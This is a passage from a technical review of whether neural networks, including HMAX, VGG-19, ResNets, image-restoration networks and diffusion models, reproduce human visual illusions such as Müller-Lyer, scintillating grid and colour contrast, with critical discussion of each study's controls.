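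HMAX had processed only black lines on a white background. It had no representation of distance, so it could not have misapplied a correction for distance, and it had not learned the statistics of natural scenes. The model therefore did not need either mechanism to produce the error. Either could still contribute to the error in people, and the model's lack of an effect at 60 degrees is consistent with a second cause. Zeman and colleagues suggest that feedback connections or training on natural scenes might bring the model closer to human results. A direct test would train a network in scenes that have depth. *Spatial Simulation of the Müller-Lyer Illusion Genesis with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mamaev and Gorbunov, 2022) proposed doing this with a network that first learns to estimate the height of objects.

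Evidence from humans also suggests that the illusion does not require long visual experience. *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks* (Ward, 2019) cites a study in which children who gained sight after years of blindness were immediately susceptible to it.

The evidence against early filtering is weaker. Zeman and colleagues examined the 20 features with the most weight in the classifier of one trained network. Most covered small regions of the image, which in HMAX means they carried fine detail, so a reliance on coarse detail did not cause the error in that network. Other kinds of filtering remain possible. One proposal is lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring units suppress each other. Changing its strength in HMAX lowered accuracy on the control images, so the researchers left the question open.

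### The error after each stage

In a follow-up study, *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion*, Zeman, Obst and Brooks (2014) asked where in HMAX the error arises. They trained five linear classifiers, one on the raw images and one on the output of each stage, again using images with crossed fins, and tested them on illusion images. This is the same procedure as fitting a linear probe to each layer.

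At each stage, they measured bias with the PSE and precision with the just noticeable difference (JND). The JND comes from the curve that plots "long" answers against the difference in length. The steeper the curve, the smaller the difference needed to change the answer. The researchers fitted a cumulative normal curve and defined the JND as 0.6745 times its standard deviation, so moving from the PSE to a length difference one JND greater raises the share of "long" answers from 50 to 75 percent. The table shows how bias and JND changed from stage to stage.

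| Input to the classifier | Bias (size of the PSE) | JND (higher means less precise) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | Largest of all stages | Highest of all stages |
| S1 | Smaller than for the raw image | Lower than for the raw image |
| C1 | Smaller than at S1 | Lower than at S1 |
| S2 | Larger than at C1, but smaller than for the raw image | Higher than at C1, but lower than for the raw image |
| C2 | Smaller than at S2 with 40-degree fins, but not with 20-degree fins | Lower than at S2 |

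At every stage, sharper fins gave a larger bias and a higher JND. The two complex stages reduced bias or JND in seven of eight comparisons, which is the basis for the paper's title.

In the first row, a linear classifier that reads raw pixels made the largest error, even though it has no Gabor filters, templates or hierarchy. HMAX therefore did not create the bias, and its stages partly removed a bias that the classifier would have had anyway. Zeman and colleagues accept that their training images may contain statistical cues to the illusion, despite their care to remove them. The 2013 result therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the model does not need the statistics of natural scenes to show the bias but may well depend on the statistics of the drawings.

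The paper also states that simple cells generally increase the error. Bias and JND both rose at S2, but at S1, the other simple stage, both were lower than for the raw image. Comparing stages is also difficult because the number of inputs to the classifier changes. The raw image has 65,536 pixels and C2 has 1,000 activations, while the training set had 1,000 pictures. A classifier with far more inputs than examples can fit accidental features of the training set, so part of the improvement may come from having fewer inputs.

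Zeman and colleagues attribute the effect of the complex stages to their tolerance of shifts in position. They reasoned that training on figures in more varied positions would make better use of this tolerance and reduce the error. To test this, they removed the horizontal variation from the training and test images and widened the vertical variation from 30 to 60 pixels. Bias and JND at C2 both rose, as predicted. But varied training images might help even a classifier without complex stages, and the researchers ran this test only at C2. For example, replacing the maximum in C1 with an average would have tested the explanation more directly.

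In their commentary on both studies, *The Müller-Lyer illusion as seen by an artificial neural network*, García-Garibay and de Lafuente (2015) accept that HMAX needs neither coarse filtering nor a carpentered world to produce the illusion. They add that people see the illusion in stereograms, where the figure becomes visible only when the brain combines the images from both eyes, so it can arise after the earliest filters. They also note that people can see that the ends of the two lines are vertically aligned while the lines still look unequal. They suggest that people asked to compare the lines compare the whole objects instead, including the fins.

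Geometry gives a rough test of this idea in HMAX. Arrowtails of length f at an angle θ add 2f cos θ to the width of a figure, and arrowheads add nothing. The fins ranged from 15 to 40 pixels, so the average was 27.5. A system that compared total widths would have an error of about 52 pixels with 20-degree fins, 42 with 40-degree fins and 28 with 60-degree fins. The errors in HMAX were 41, 12.5 and 0 pixels. These are fairly close to the prediction at 20 degrees but far below it at 40 and 60, so HMAX does something other than compare total widths. It may respond to the fins only when they lie nearly in line with the shaft, where they look most like an extension of it.

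### Tilt in Skye's Oblique Grating

Skye's Oblique Grating is a variant of the café wall illusion. Four parallel horizontal bars appear to tilt because small black and white diamonds alternate along them. Swapping the black and white diamonds reverses the apparent tilt. Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024), in *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye’s Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, made 144 versions, using 12 bar colours, six diamond sizes and both arrangements of the diamonds. They asked 23 people to match the apparent tilt by rotating four plain bars. The average tilt was below 0.8 degrees for every version. The researchers labelled the 89 versions with an average tilt of 0.4 degrees or less "no illusion" and the other 55 "with illusion".

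They then further trained eight object-recognition networks on 24,000 images of bars with a real tilt, divided at the same 0.4-degree threshold. Every network reached more than 90 percent accuracy on new images of this kind. On the 144 illusion images, where all the bars are horizontal, agreement with the human labels ranged from 90.28 percent for ResNet101, a convolutional network with 101 layers, down to 61.81 percent for VGG19, a simpler network with 19 layers. Answering "no illusion" every time would also score 61.81 percent (89 out of 144).

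A high score does not prove that a network registered a tilt. People saw little tilt with five of the colours, including green, cyan and yellow, or with the two largest diamond sizes. A rule that used only colour and diamond size would sort nearly all of the images correctly. A network whose output varied with colour or diamond size for some unrelated reason could also score well. A more informative experiment would have trained the networks to distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise tilt, then checked whether swapping the diamonds reversed the answer. That reversal is the test for a stimulus-driven error, but the two categories in this experiment ignored direction.

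To find the layer responsible, Zhang and colleagues used a variant of RSA that measures the distance between activations directly instead of comparing two tables of distances. At several depths of ResNet101, and for eight levels of tilt, they compared the activations for an illusion image with those for an image whose bars really had the tilt that people reported. The activations for matching images were closest in the early layers and moved apart with depth. The same happened in a copy of ResNet101 without the extra training on tilted bars, where the similarity fell faster. When they trained only the shallow part as a separate network, its distances resembled those in the early layers of the full network. They conclude that the illusion probably originates in early layers, which may correspond to the primary visual cortex.

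The pattern has a simpler explanation. Early layers preserve much of the image's detail, and the images in each pair share the same layout of four long bars. A 560-pixel bar tilted by 0.4 degrees rises only about 4 pixels from end to end, so an early layer would represent the two images similarly even if the diamonds had no effect. The comparison lacks a control image, such as the same horizontal bars with the diamonds rearranged so that people see no tilt. If the illusion image were closer to the tilted image than this control was, the similarity would be some evidence of the illusion.

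The results also conflict. Zhang and colleagues report that the last layers show no illusion-like response, but the answers that matched human judgements came from the end of the network. The information the classifier used must have reached those layers, even though the distances there don't reveal it. Ablation or activation patching could have shown which early units the answer depended on, but the researchers relied on distances and on heat maps of the image regions that influenced the answer. They also tested only one trained copy of each network, which they list as a limitation because copies that start from different random weights can develop different representations.

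### Contextual illusions in more recent networks

Training on object recognition alone may be enough to produce some length errors. Ward tested VGG19 with no training on lines. She took the vector for a Müller-Lyer figure from the last layer before the labels, compared it with the vectors for comparison items of different lengths, and counted the closest item as the network's choice. The network's choices made the line 37 percent too short with one kind of fin and 5 percent too short with the other. People tested in a similar way saw the line as 16 percent too short with arrowheads and 22 percent too long with arrowtails. The gap between the two versions was similar, at 32 points for the network and 38 for people, but the network's results were shifted towards shorter lines. The network did not show the Ponzo illusion, and its response to the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller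 among large circles than among small ones, differed greatly from the human one. Ward notes that this method compares whole images, whereas a person can attend to the line and ignore the fins.

In the conference poster *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, Jang and Sinha (2025) addressed that difficulty with two analyses. Their networks were also trained on ImageNet, and the figures included the Müller-Lyer, Ponzo and Ebbinghaus illusions and the Delboeuf illusion, in which a surrounding ring changes the apparent size of a disc. They first measured responses at the target's location, which varied with its physical size but not with the surrounding context. They then decoded size from the pattern of activations across each layer and found errors like those of people in the deeper layers.

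This is the reverse of the order that Zhang and colleagues propose for tilt. It is consistent with units in deeper layers covering larger areas, which lets a single unit respond to both a line and its fins. But these larger areas also mean that a decoder in a deep layer may use the fins as evidence of length even if the network never combines them in that way. Jang and Sinha call their results preliminary, and the poster's abstract doesn't give the size of the effects or the layer numbers.

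A larger set of tests suggests the opposite for the Müller-Lyer illusion. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) provides image sets for 30 findings from psychology, and its March 2026 version reports results for 15 networks, including vision transformers and recent convolutional networks. The researchers fitted linear probes, which they call decoders, to the layers of each network. They trained the decoders to estimate a length or size from scrambled versions of each figure, which contain the same parts without the illusory arrangement, and then tested them on the intact figure.

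For each network, Biscione and colleagues report the layer with the largest difference between conditions, which makes finding an illusion more likely. Even so, most networks did not show the Müller-Lyer effect, and results for the Ebbinghaus illusion were mixed. Most networks did show the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical arcs looks longer, but some estimates were about ten times the real size. Results often varied widely between layers, and some similarities to human vision disappeared under closer analysis.

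Differences between the networks may explain part of this disagreement, and the images used to fit the decoders may also contribute. Zeman and colleagues trained their classifiers on lines with crossed fins and found a bias even in raw pixels. Biscione and colleagues trained theirs on lines with fins scattered elsewhere in the picture, which trains a decoder to ignore detached fins but gives it no examples of fins attached to the line. Fitting decoders to the same layer with both sets of images would show how much of the reported illusion comes from the network and how much from the decoder.

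## Brightness illusions from early filters and from late layers

The measured Müller-Lyer error in a network depends on the decoder that turns activations into a length. Networks that take in an image and output another need no such decoder for brightness. If one receives two equal greys and returns unequal ones, the error is visible in the output pixels. Experiments with these networks suggest that simple local filters, like those in early vision, produce several brightness illusions. Experiments with networks trained to recognise objects suggest that the scintillating grid, a related illusion, arises in much deeper layers.

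### Illusions in networks that restore images

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues trained three small networks on photographs. One learned to remove random noise, one to sharpen blurred pictures, and one to remove the tint that coloured light gives to a scene. Each had one hidden layer with eight 5 × 5 pixel filters. Their follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), used networks with two and four hidden layers and replaced the colour task with "restoration", which meant removing both noise and blur. It also tested a 17-layer denoising network from another research group.

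They passed five classic figures through the networks. In some, people see contrast, an apparent shift in brightness away from that of the surroundings. In others, people see assimilation, a shift towards it.

- **Dungeon:** Large grey squares lie within a pattern of smaller elements and seem to take on some of its brightness (assimilation).
- **Hong-Shevell:** A grey ring lies among concentric dark and light rings, and its apparent brightness depends on their arrangement.
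- **White's illusion:** Short grey bars replace parts of black or white stripes. The bars on the black stripes look lighter, although white stripes border their long sides.
- **Luminance gradient:** Equal grey discs lie on a background that shades from dark to light, and the disc at the dark end looks lighter (contrast).
- **Chevreul:** Uniform bands run in steps from dark to light. Each band seems lighter next to its darker neighbour and darker next to its lighter one.

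The table shows the greyscale results. "Yes" means that the output shifted in the direction people report.

| Task and hidden layers | Dungeon | Hong-Shevell | White | Gradient | Chevreul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour correction, 1 | Opposite | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deblurring, 1 | Opposite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denoising, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
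| Deblurring, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restoration, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denoising, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deblurring, 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restoration, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denoising, 17-layer network | Very weak | No | No | Very weak | No |

With coloured versions of the figures, the networks with two hidden layers again showed illusions in the same direction as humans in four cases, but they reversed the gradient illusion.

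The size of the pattern mattered too. In the smallest denoising network, the greyscale Dungeon effect disappeared when the squares were 8 pixels wide or more. Larger patterns also weaken such effects in people. But shrinking the squares weakened the network's effect too, whereas people usually see a stronger effect in finer patterns. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues enlarged the filters to 15 × 15 pixels, reducing the squares from 4 pixels to 3 turned assimilation into contrast. The error therefore depends on the size of the pattern relative to the filters, as one would expect of a stimulus-driven error.

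### The network as a single filter

A fixed filter can produce either contrast or assimilation, depending on its weights. Subtracting part of the surround produces contrast, as in the earlier grey-patch example. In a toy filter where each output is the centre minus 0.3 times the surround, a grey of 0.5 becomes 0.44 on a background of 0.2 and 0.26 on a background of 0.8. If the filter instead blurs, adding 0.7 times the centre to 0.3 times the surround, it produces assimilation, and the same grey becomes 0.41 on the dark background and 0.59 on the light one.

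To find out what filters the small networks had learned, Gomez-Villa and colleagues approximated a whole network by one matrix:

r ≈ M · i

Here i lists the pixel values of an input patch and r lists the output values. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values. Each row of M holds the weights of the input pixels for one output value. The researchers fitted M by linear regression on 130,000 patches. For the restoration network with two hidden layers, M accounted for about 94 percent of the response to natural images.

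The rows of M combine a blur within each colour channel with centre-surround weights on the other channels. M's eigenvectors are the patterns b for which M · b = λb, so the network returns them with their shape unchanged and their strength multiplied by λ. The patterns with the highest λ were light and dark waves, followed by waves that alternated between pink and green or between yellow-orange and blue. Human colour vision also codes colours as opposed pairs. The network's treatment of coarse and fine waves also resembled human contrast sensitivity, which describes how easily people detect stripes of different widths.

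None of this was part of the training task, but it follows from the statistics of photographs. The best linear filter for removing noise, known as the Wiener filter, multiplies each wave pattern by

S / (S + N)

where S is the pattern's average power in clean photographs and N is its power in the noise. Photographs have more power in coarse patterns than in fine ones, so this filter keeps coarse detail and suppresses fine detail. The formula has the same form as the estimate of speed in Weiss and colleagues' model of motion, with a prior about photographs in place of the prior about speed.

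Deblurring requires a filter that strengthens fine detail, and such a filter exaggerates the steps between uniform bands. This fits the Chevreul results, in which every network that learned to remove blur showed the illusion and none of the others did.

The filters also explain a failure to reproduce human colour contrast. When people match a colour seen on a coloured background, they usually see it shifted away from the background colour, as the subtracting filter in the toy example would shift it. Gomez-Villa and colleagues simulated this experiment by searching for the colour that, on a neutral background, gave the same output as the test colour on the coloured background. This avoids assuming that the output pixels are what the network "perceives". The networks with four hidden layers made errors about as large as people's, but towards the background colour. These networks blur the colour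 channels, like the toy example's blurring filter, so the background leaks into the patch.

Blur alone can't explain why the small networks showed contrast in the grey gradient figure. In a grey image, all three colour channels have equal values, so the centre-surround weights from the other channels might outweigh the blur. Setting those weights to zero in M would test this.

The linear analysis doesn't show which layer produces the illusion, because M summarises the whole network from input to output. The 94 percent refers to natural images, and in the paper's example, the approximation resembled the real output more closely for a photograph than for an illusion. "Early" therefore means that simple local filtering, without any object recognition, is enough to produce much of the effect.

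### A better denoiser with weaker illusions

The 17-layer network left the figures almost unchanged. It was also a much better denoiser, leaving 2 percent of the clean signal unrecovered, compared with 11 percent for the networks with two hidden layers and 10 percent for those with four. A single matrix explained only 40 percent of its response.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that the deeper network is too specialised in removing noise to show illusions in these figures. The figures contain no noise, so a network that separates noise from picture accurately has nothing to remove. They add that 17 successive stages may be an unrealistic model of early vision. If the first explanation is right, adding noise to the figures, as in the earlier test for a learned prior, should bring the illusions back.

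The near absence of illusions also follows from measuring them at the network's output. The target output for a clean picture is the picture itself, so a perfect restorer can't have an illusion at its output, whatever its hidden layers represent. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) note that earlier evidence of brightness illusions in networks came from outputs, a limitation that also affects work on denoising diffusion models.

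Reproducing White's illusion is weak evidence that a model shares the human mechanism, because models with very different tasks reproduce it. *An Evolutionary Hypothesis for White's Illusion* (2026) compares eight computational models on thirteen displays. A hand-designed filter model called ODOG and several variants predicted the illusion. A network in *A deep convolutional neural network trained to infer surface reflectance* learned to separate the shade of a surface from the light falling on it, and it showed White's illusion but not simultaneous contrast. *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2026) reports a wide range of lightness illusions in networks that learned to rebuild photographs from their edges.

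### The scintillating grid in VGG-19

In the scintillating grid, grey bars cross on a black background with a white disc at each crossing, and dark smudges seem to flicker inside the discs as the viewer's eyes move. Sun and Dekel (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained Deep Neural Network Exhibits Illusion-Like Response to the Scintillating Grid*, looked for a similar effect in the hidden layers of VGG-19, a network trained only to classify photographs. They reasoned that if the network represents white discs as partly black, its representations of a grid with white discs and a grid with black discs should be unexpectedly similar.

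They drew a grid with 25 discs in 21 versions, raising the whiteness γ of the discs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in steps of 0.05. The bars stayed at 0.5. They compared each version with the black-disc version by a dissimilarity R, the average difference between the activations in a layer:

R = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here a and b are the activations of the same unit for the two images, and n is the number of units. Without an illusion, Sun and Dekel expected R to rise steadily with γ. To measure a departure from this, they fitted a straight line to R from γ = 0 to the peak, extended it to γ = 1, and calculated the deviation area D between the line and the observed values:

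D = ∫ (R_line − R_observed) dγ, from the peak to γ = 1

In fc8, the last fully connected layer, R rose until γ = 0.55 and then fell, and D was 0.48. Without the bars, a version in which people see no smudges, R kept rising and D was 0. D averaged 0.26 over 30 versions of the illusion, compared with 0.011 for 11 control grids and 0.076 for 19 natural and synthetic images. The peak in R was also close to the human threshold in an earlier experiment, where about half of eight people saw the illusion at a whiteness near 0.60.

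### Lost contrast as a rival explanation

The peak at 0.55 is one step from 0.5, the grey of the bars. Near that value the 25 discs blend into the crossings and disappear as shapes. The network might group the black-disc and white-disc pictures together because both contain discs that stand out from the bars.

This is enough to produce a peak in a toy layer with two units. Unit A outputs half the disc's whiteness, and unit B outputs the absolute difference in whiteness between the disc and the bar.

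| Disc | Unit A | Unit B | R from the black disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| White (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The white disc is closer to the black one than the grey disc is, although unit A represents the brightness of all three correctly.

Sun and Dekel anticipated the problem and drew a thin border of whiteness 0.8 around every disc to preserve its outline. They argued that if loss of shape caused the peak, the peak would occur at 0.8, where the disc matches its border. But the inside of the disc still matches the bars at 0.5. The border was also only one pixel wide in a 768 × 768 image, which they then shrank to 224 × 224, so it was less than a third of a pixel wide in the network's input.

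In their second control, they replaced black discs with white ones, a few at a time, and R rose linearly. They took this as support for the illusion, because each white disc should add the same amount of illusion. But lost contrast would also make R rise linearly, because a disc that switches directly from black to white never matches the bars.

In a later article, *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, Sun and Dekel (2021) used better controls. They tested 375 versions of the grid, with five grid sizes, three disc sizes and 25 positions. The border was now one pixel wide after shrinking, and they also tried no border and borders of two and three pixels. This time they compared every image with the white-disc version, and R peaked at a whiteness of 0.45.

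When Sun and Dekel removed the bars or moved them away from the discs, the dip in R disappeared on average. Neither result rules out lost contrast as the cause, because discs on a black background blend in only when they are black themselves. Wavy bars are a better control because they still pass behind the discs but weaken the illusion in people. They also weakened the effect in the network. The most direct control is a uniform grey background of 0.5, against which the discs vanish halfway through the series without causing an illusion. Sun and Dekel report that the grid had significantly different effects from this control throughout both networks they tested. They conclude that lost contrast or shape does not fully explain the result, but how much it does explain remains open.

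The position of the peak is another reason for caution. It was at 0.55 when the reference image had black discs and at 0.45 when it had white ones. If the peak marked the whiteness at which the illusion begins, changing the reference should not have moved it. Both positions fit the lost-contrast explanation, under which R is highest near 0.5 and the ordinary difference in brightness pushes the peak slightly away from the reference. But the shift is only two steps, and other details changed between the studies, so it can't show which explanation is right. A stronger test would change the grey of the bars to 0.3, check whether the peak follows, and measure people's thresholds on the same images.

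The agreement with human thresholds also looks weaker in the later article. Sun and Dekel scored the strength of the illusion themselves and were the only observers. Their scores reached half their maximum at a whiteness of 0.45, compared with 0.3 for the effect in VGG-19 and 0.2 in ResNet-101.

### How the onset moved to earlier layers

VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three fully connected layers. Layer conv5_3 is the third convolution in the fifth block, and relu5_1 is the output of that block's first convolution with negative values set to zero.

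| | 2019 preprint | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Reference image | Black discs | White discs |
| Measure | Deviation area D | Drop d from the highest earlier R |
| Effect in VGG-19 | Begins at relu5_1, disappears at conv5_3, returns after relu5_4 and lasts to fc8 | Begins at conv3_2, grows until relu5_2, then stays level to fc8 |
| Effect in a ResNet | Weak in ResNet-152 | Clear in ResNet-101, growing through the middle layers |

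The onset therefore moved from the thirteenth convolution (conv5_1) to the sixth (conv3_2). A unit in conv3_2 depends on 32 × 32 pixels of the image, enough to cover one disc and the bars that cross behind it, compared with 156 × 156 pixels for a unit in conv5_1. If the more recent result is right, the response does not need units that cover a large part of the grid.

Part of the difference may come from a flaw in D. Suppose R rises in a straight line to 1.1 at γ = 0.55 and then stays almost flat. If it then dips to 1.09, the peak is at γ = 0.55 and D is about 0.2. If it creeps up to 1.11, the peak is at γ = 1 and D is 0. A very small change in R can therefore make the effect seem to vanish at one layer and return a little later. The measure d in the 2021 article does not jump this way, because a small dip in R always gives a small d. The gradual rise of d through the layers is therefore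 more credible.

The ResNet results also changed between the preprint and the 2021 article. The preprint reports an average D of 0.083 for the illusion in ResNet-152, compared with 0.056 for control grids and 0.036 for other images. With standard errors of 0.024 to 0.029, the difference from the control grids could easily be due to chance. In the 2021 article, ResNet-101 separated the illusion grid from every other set of images with p < 10⁻¹¹⁰. This p-value overstates the evidence because it treats 375 closely related drawings as independent observations.

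Neither study changed activations to test which layer causes the effect. One such test would replace the activations around the discs in conv3_2 with those from the wavy-bar version and check whether the dip in fc8 shrinks. Sun and Dekel suggest that the human illusion may likewise arise after the primary visual cortex, whereas the classic explanation places it in the retina. The comparison is uncertain because people see the smudges only when they move their eyes, while both networks process a still image.

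### The effect in 51 networks

In *Comparing Brain-Score and ImageNet performance with responses to the scintillating grid illusion*, Kraus, Verkerk and Keemink (2025) repeated the experiment on 51 networks, using Sun and Dekel's images and each network's penultimate layer. They measured how far the dissimilarity fell after its peak, then subtracted the same measure for control images. The subtraction matters because in some networks, such as EfficientNetB6, the dissimilarity also fell after its peak for the controls.

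The effect was statistically significant in 41 networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-101. Seven of the ten transformers without convolutions showed no strong effect. Across all the networks, the strength of the effect barely correlated with accuracy on ImageNet (−0.06) or with Brain-Score (−0.15), a set of benchmarks that compares networks with brain recordings and behaviour.

Kraus and colleagues conclude that Brain-Score may be incomplete, since networks don't score higher for sharing this illusion. The weak correlation between Brain-Score and their illusion measure could equally mean that their measure doesn't capture the illusion. The controls they name, grids without bars and grids with offset bars, don't rule out lost contrast as an explanation. They also used RSA tables to compare every disc brightness with every other, and the patterns varied greatly between networks that all showed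 the effect. A shared dip in R may therefore come from several different representations.

### Attribution maps in BRI3L

In *BRI3L*, Roy, Roy and colleagues (2024) took another approach to finding the layers involved. They generated 22,366 brightness illusions of five types, including White's illusion, simultaneous contrast and the Hermann grid, in which dark spots appear where light bars cross. They also made 1,149 similar images without an illusion. Seven people judged a sample. In the simultaneous-contrast figures, a grey of 150 on a scale from 0 to 255 looked about 43 units darker than it was. The researchers then trained ResNet-18 to tell illusions from non-illusions, and it reached 99.56 percent accuracy. A second network learned to mark the regions that people see as darker.

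Roy and colleagues compared layers using Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of the image contributes to the network's answer through a given layer. The maps for the illusion-trained ResNet-18 differed most from those for an ImageNet-trained copy in the lower layers, which emphasised boundaries between different greys. They conclude that perceiving brightness illusions is primarily a low- and mid-level task.

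The maps don't support a conclusion about perception, because the network learned from labels that identified which images were illusions. It could classify the images correctly by recognising stripes or grids while representing every grey accurately. The lower layers would still matter, since they detect the edges of those patterns. The maps therefore locate the evidence for a label. Showing where the illusion arises would require finding a layer that represents equal greys as unequal.

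The second network is a better test because it has to use the context to mark which of two equal patches looks darker. Roy and colleagues trained it on all but one type of illusion and tested it on the missing type. For White's illusion, it classified 97.45 percent of pixels correctly, but its overlap score was only 0.50 out of 1. If that score averages the dark region and the background, as such scores usually do, a network that marked nothing could do almost as well. If the dark region filled 2.55 percent of the image, that network would classify 97.45 percent of pixels correctly and have an overlap score of 0.49. The paper's examples look better than these scores suggest, including a series in which the marked patch switches sides as White's illusion turns into simultaneous contrast. Researchers could use attribution maps for that series to choose which units to ablate, then test whether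 the switch depends on them.

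## Colour contrast inside image-generating diffusion models

A diffusion model makes a picture by applying a denoising network many times, starting from random noise. An accurate denoiser can represent an illusion in its hidden layers without showing it in its output, so Ranka and Chopra compared activations inside these networks. Their main stimuli show colour contrast, in which two patches of the same colour look different because their surroundings differ. They conclude that the networks represent this difference internally but that it never appears in the picture. By contrast, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, found human-like shifts in pictures decoded partway through the diffusion process.

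### The noising step and the U-Net

To train a denoising network, researchers add random noise to a photograph and adjust the network until it predicts that noise accurately. At step t, the noisy image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x₀ is the original image, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t rises. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) uses 1,000 steps and pixel values from −1 to 1. The variance β of each step's noise rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps so far. At step 50, the weights are about 0.985 for the image and 0.17 for the noise, so a pixel of 0.40 with a noise value of 1 becomes 0.394 + 0.170 = 0.564. At step 150, the weights are 0.89 and 0.46. By step 900, the image has a weight below 0.02.

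To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs through the steps in reverse. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and a formula uses the prediction to calculate a slightly cleaner image.

The network that predicts the noise is often a U-Net, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls the dominant architecture for this task. Its encoder processes the image on successively coarser grids. Each position on a grid holds many activations, and a channel maps one of these activations across all positions. The coarsest grid is the bottleneck, where convolutional layers and self-attention combine information from distant parts of the image. The decoder then returns the grid to full size. Skip connections copy activations from the encoder to the decoder, so fine detail can reach the output without passing through the bottleneck.

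Ranka and Chopra's main model is a U-Net trained to generate photographs of churches. Its encoder has six levels and halves the image's 256-pixel width five times, so the bottleneck is an 8 × 8 grid. Each position in this grid holds 512 activations and corresponds to at least 32 × 32 pixels of the image.

Diffusion transformers process image tokens through a stack of equal-sized layers, called blocks, with no bottleneck and no skip connections of this kind. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that they produce better images than earlier diffusion models with a similar amount of computation.

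### Activations at two identical regions

Ranka and Chopra tested six denoising models: three U-Nets that work on pixels, two that work on a compressed version of the image, and the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2. For comparison, they tested three models trained to classify photographs. The stimuli were 35 colour illusions from GVIL, a collection for testing vision-language models. In each illusion, two boxes mark regions that are the same colour but look different. A matching control image shows the objects on a plain white background.

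They added noise to each illusion, usually at step 50 or 150, and ran the network once. At every layer, they subtracted the average activation in one box from the average in the other. To measure how consistent this difference Δ was across images, they used Cohen's d:

d = mean of Δ / standard deviation of Δ

For example, if five images give differences of 2, −1, 3, 0 and 1, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.58 and d is 0.63. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

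At the attention layer in the church model's bottleneck, d was 0.663 at step 50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.282 to 1.256) and 0.531 at step 150. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.663 means about three quarters of the images differ in the same direction. The table shows each model's largest d, regardless of sign, and includes a larger classification transformer, ViT-L/16.

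| Model | Trained for | Highest d | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church U-Net | Denoising | 0.663 | Bottleneck attention |
| Bedroom U-Net | Denoising | 0.573 | Last decoder level |
| Face U-Net | Denoising | 0.722 | First decoder level |
| Compressed face U-Net | Denoising | 0.982 | First decoder level, attention |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Denoising | 0.656 | Bottleneck attention |
| DiT-XL/2 | Denoising | 0.711 | Block 26, the second-last |
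| ResNet-50 | Classification | 0.485 | Last group of layers |
| ViT-B/16 | Classification | 0.288 | Block 8 |
| VGG-19 | Classification | 0.269 | Differs between appendices |
| ViT-L/16 | Classification | 0.207 | Block 0 |

The layers that represent the illusion differ between models. In the face U-Net, the bottleneck layers showed almost no effect, although the network has the same general design as the church U-Net. Ranka and Chopra suggest that the training images determine where a network represents the illusion.

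The effect size d also depends on how the 512 channels are reduced to one number per position. Taking the highest activation at each position gives 0.663, while three other methods, including the average and the length of the vector, give 0.36 to 0.39. The effect has the same direction under all four methods, but only taking the highest activation gives a medium effect.

Searching many layers also makes a high d more likely by chance. Ranka and Chopra measured this effect by shuffling the labels of the two boxes 10,000 times and recording the highest d among 246 combinations of layer and step. The highest d exceeded 0.694 in 5 percent of the shuffles. Several peaks in the table are below 0.694, though the threshold may differ in other models. This problem affects the church result less, because Ranka and Chopra chose the bottleneck layers before looking at the data. The shuffling test gave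 p = 0.028 for that attention layer alone. This p-value corresponds to a d of about 0.38 in 35 images, so the test probably used one of the weaker measures.

### Differences in the surroundings

The identical patches have different surroundings, so any unit that takes input from both a patch and part of its surroundings can respond differently to the two regions without representing an illusion. For example, a unit that blurs the patch into its surroundings produces assimilation, the opposite of colour contrast. Ranka and Chopra's main measure would still count this unit as sensitive to the illusion, because it ignores the sign of d.

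The bottleneck is especially prone to this problem because its grid is so coarse. The boxes make the problem worse because they still include some of the background next to each patch, even though Ranka and Chopra shrank them by 10 percent.

In one of several controls that bear on this objection, Ranka and Chopra shuffled the pixels inside one box, which kept its colours but destroyed their arrangement. At the bottleneck attention layer, d fell from 0.663 to 0.206, but in the deepest encoder layer it rose from 0.191 to 0.384 at step 150. They conclude that the bottleneck responds to the arrangement of the figure and the encoder layer to local colour and texture. But colour contrast depends on what surrounds the patch, and the shuffle left everything outside the box unchanged. It also turned a plain patch and its edge into a speckled texture, so the two regions were no longer physically alike.

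In another control, Ranka and Chopra changed the distant surroundings by rotating the whole image 180 degrees and pasting the two original boxes back in place. The average difference at the bottleneck barely changed, from 3.24 to 3.49. They conclude that distant surroundings do not drive the signal, but acknowledge that the pasted boxes preserve the background right next to the patches. The confidence interval for the change is also very wide, from −3.9 to 3.0, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to one about as large as the original difference.

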